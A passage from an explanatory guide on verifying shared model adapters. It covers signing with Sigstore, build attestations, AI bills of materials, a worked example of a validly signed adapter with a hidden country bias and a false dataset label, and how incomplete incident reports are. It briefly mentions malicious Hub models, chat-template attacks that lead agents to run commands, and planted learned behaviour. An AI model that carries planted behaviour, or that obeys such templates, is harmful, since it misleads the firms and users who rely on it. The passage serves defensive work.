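A hash doesn't show who made the file, but an uploader can add a digital signature for this purpose. The uploader signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a tool for signing whole model folders. It can work with Sigstore, a free service, so that uploaders don't have to guard a private key for years.

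1. The tool calculates a hash for every file in the folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The uploader logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and the tool creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate expires after a few minutes.
4. The tool signs the list with the private key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit.
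5. The uploader publishes the signature file with the adapter.
6. The user enters the account that should have signed. The tool recalculates the hashes and checks them against the signature, the certificate and the log.

A successful check proves that somebody who controlled that account signed these files at about the time in the log. Sigstore certifies the link between the key and the account. If a thief uses a stolen Hugging Face token to replace the adapter, the check fails because the thief can't log in to the uploader's Google account. It also fails if someone at the hub or a mirror site changes a file.

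The account in step 6 has to come from a source other than the download page. The people behind "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" could have signed their files with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed only for users who required the signature to come from OpenAI's account. Users also need to reject unsigned files, since an attacker can delete a signature.

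### Attestations and bills of materials

A signature is made after training, so it doesn't show how the uploader produced the files. A build attestation is a signed statement of how they were produced, issued by the service that ran the job. For an adapter, it could record which version of a training script ran, on which service, and the hash of the resulting file.

The engineer verifies the service's signature, compares the hash with that of the downloaded adapter, and reads the script. If everything matches, the service has attested that this job produced this file. This guards against uploaders who publish one script but train with another, and against anyone who swaps the file between training and upload. It doesn't help with an adapter trained on a home computer, because no independent service observed the job.

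The attestation may also not cover the training data. If the script downloads `reviews.csv` from a website during training, the attestation may identify the script but not the file's contents. An attestation that includes the file's hash is better, because the engineer can later check whether a copy of the data is the same. The engineer still has to trust the service, which the cryptographic proofs of training in the previous section don't require.

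An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. Two standard formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. A bill for the firm's classifier would list the adapter, BERT-base, the source dataset, the software and the licences, ideally with versions and hashes. Listing an entry doesn't prove that it is correct, and a program that fills in the bill from a model card will copy the card's mistakes. If the uploader signs the bill, the signature shows who made the claims.

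The inventory is most useful after something goes wrong. If an uploader announces that an adapter was trained on mislabelled reviews, a firm with 40 classifiers can search its bills and find the three that use it. Without the bills, someone would have to check every project, and a merged adapter might leave no trace there.

### A valid signature on a biased adapter

Suppose an uploader trains a film-review LoRA for BERT-base on reviews from a web forum, and the LoRA learns the bias against country A from the earlier example. The uploader writes "SST-2" on the card because more people search for it, then signs the folder:

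```
README.md                   hash 1
adapter_config.json         hash 2
adapter_model.safetensors   hash 3
signed by: uploader@example.org
```

The engineer pins the commit, downloads the files and runs the check. All three hashes match, the certificate belongs to the right account and the log contains the signature. The weights are in safetensors, so they load without running any code. These results are all correct, but when the engineer builds the filter for abusive messages, it wrongly flags polite messages that name country A three times as often as polite messages that name country B.

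The signature also covers the false label, because the label is in `README.md`. Any change to the label, even a correction, would make the check fail. For example, if someone at the hub replaced "SST-2" with the name of the forum, hash 1 would no longer match.

An attestation with the hash of the training file would have shown the engineer that the file differed from the published SST-2 file. This wouldn't have proved that the label was false, because an honest uploader who removed a column or reordered the reviews would also get a different hash. But the engineer could have asked for the script that prepared the file. The engineer would still have had to run the test with swapped country names to find the bias.

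The signature is still useful here because the uploader can't easily deny having published the file. If other adapters by the same person carry the same signature, the firm also knows which ones to test again.

### How common signing is

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three other sites for sharing software. Signatures were rare on Hugging Face and the two other sites where they were optional, but nearly every package had one on Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires them. Requiring signatures may therefore increase signing more than better tools would.

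The study covered Hugging Face before OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025, and it didn't count adapters separately. The chip company NVIDIA has since started signing the models it publishes in its own catalogue, but one large company's practice is little evidence of whether hobbyists sign the LoRAs they upload.

As long as signatures are rare, an engineer can infer almost nothing from a missing one. If 1% of honest uploaders sign and no dishonest ones do, rejecting unsigned adapters would remove every bad file along with 99% of the good ones. If a hub required signatures, dishonest uploaders would sign too, but with an account that the hub could block.

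### What incident reports miss

Incident reports include only what somebody noticed, and several of these attacks were discovered because the attackers made mistakes. Pluto Security found the first wave of fake Qwen2 models because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. JFrog's case was discovered when the agent stole its own passwords. The imitation of Privacy Filter was at the top of a public list. More careful attackers may have gone unnoticed.

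Even a scan of the whole hub shows only what is there at the time. Hugging Face had disabled JFrog's 13 repositories two days before Düzgün's scan, so the five malicious models don't include them. Five in 3,273,389 repositories is about 1.5 per million, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of those repositories held GGUF files. Among those, the rate was about 22 per million. Neither rate estimates how many adapters are harmful.

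Download counts don't show how many people an attack harmed, either. One person or automatic system can download a file many times, and Antipov reports the researchers' warning that downloads are not the same as infected servers. In both chat-template attacks, the user had to take a further step, such as pasting a command or giving an agent permission to run one.

Harmful learned behaviour is much less likely to be reported than malicious code. Malicious code contacts a server, slows down a machine or leaves files behind, and security companies have tools to detect these signs. A biased adapter produces a wrong label, which the firm's staff might attribute to the base model, their own training examples or an unusual complaint. They would have no particular reason to tell the hub.

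Suppose each adapter with planted behaviour has a 1% chance of being noticed and reported. If a hub had 100 of them, there would be a 37% chance of no reports, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. With 300, the chance would be about 5%. Researchers would learn more by testing a random sample than by waiting for complaints. If they tested 300 adapters with a method that never missed a certain fault, and found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the hub's adapters had it.
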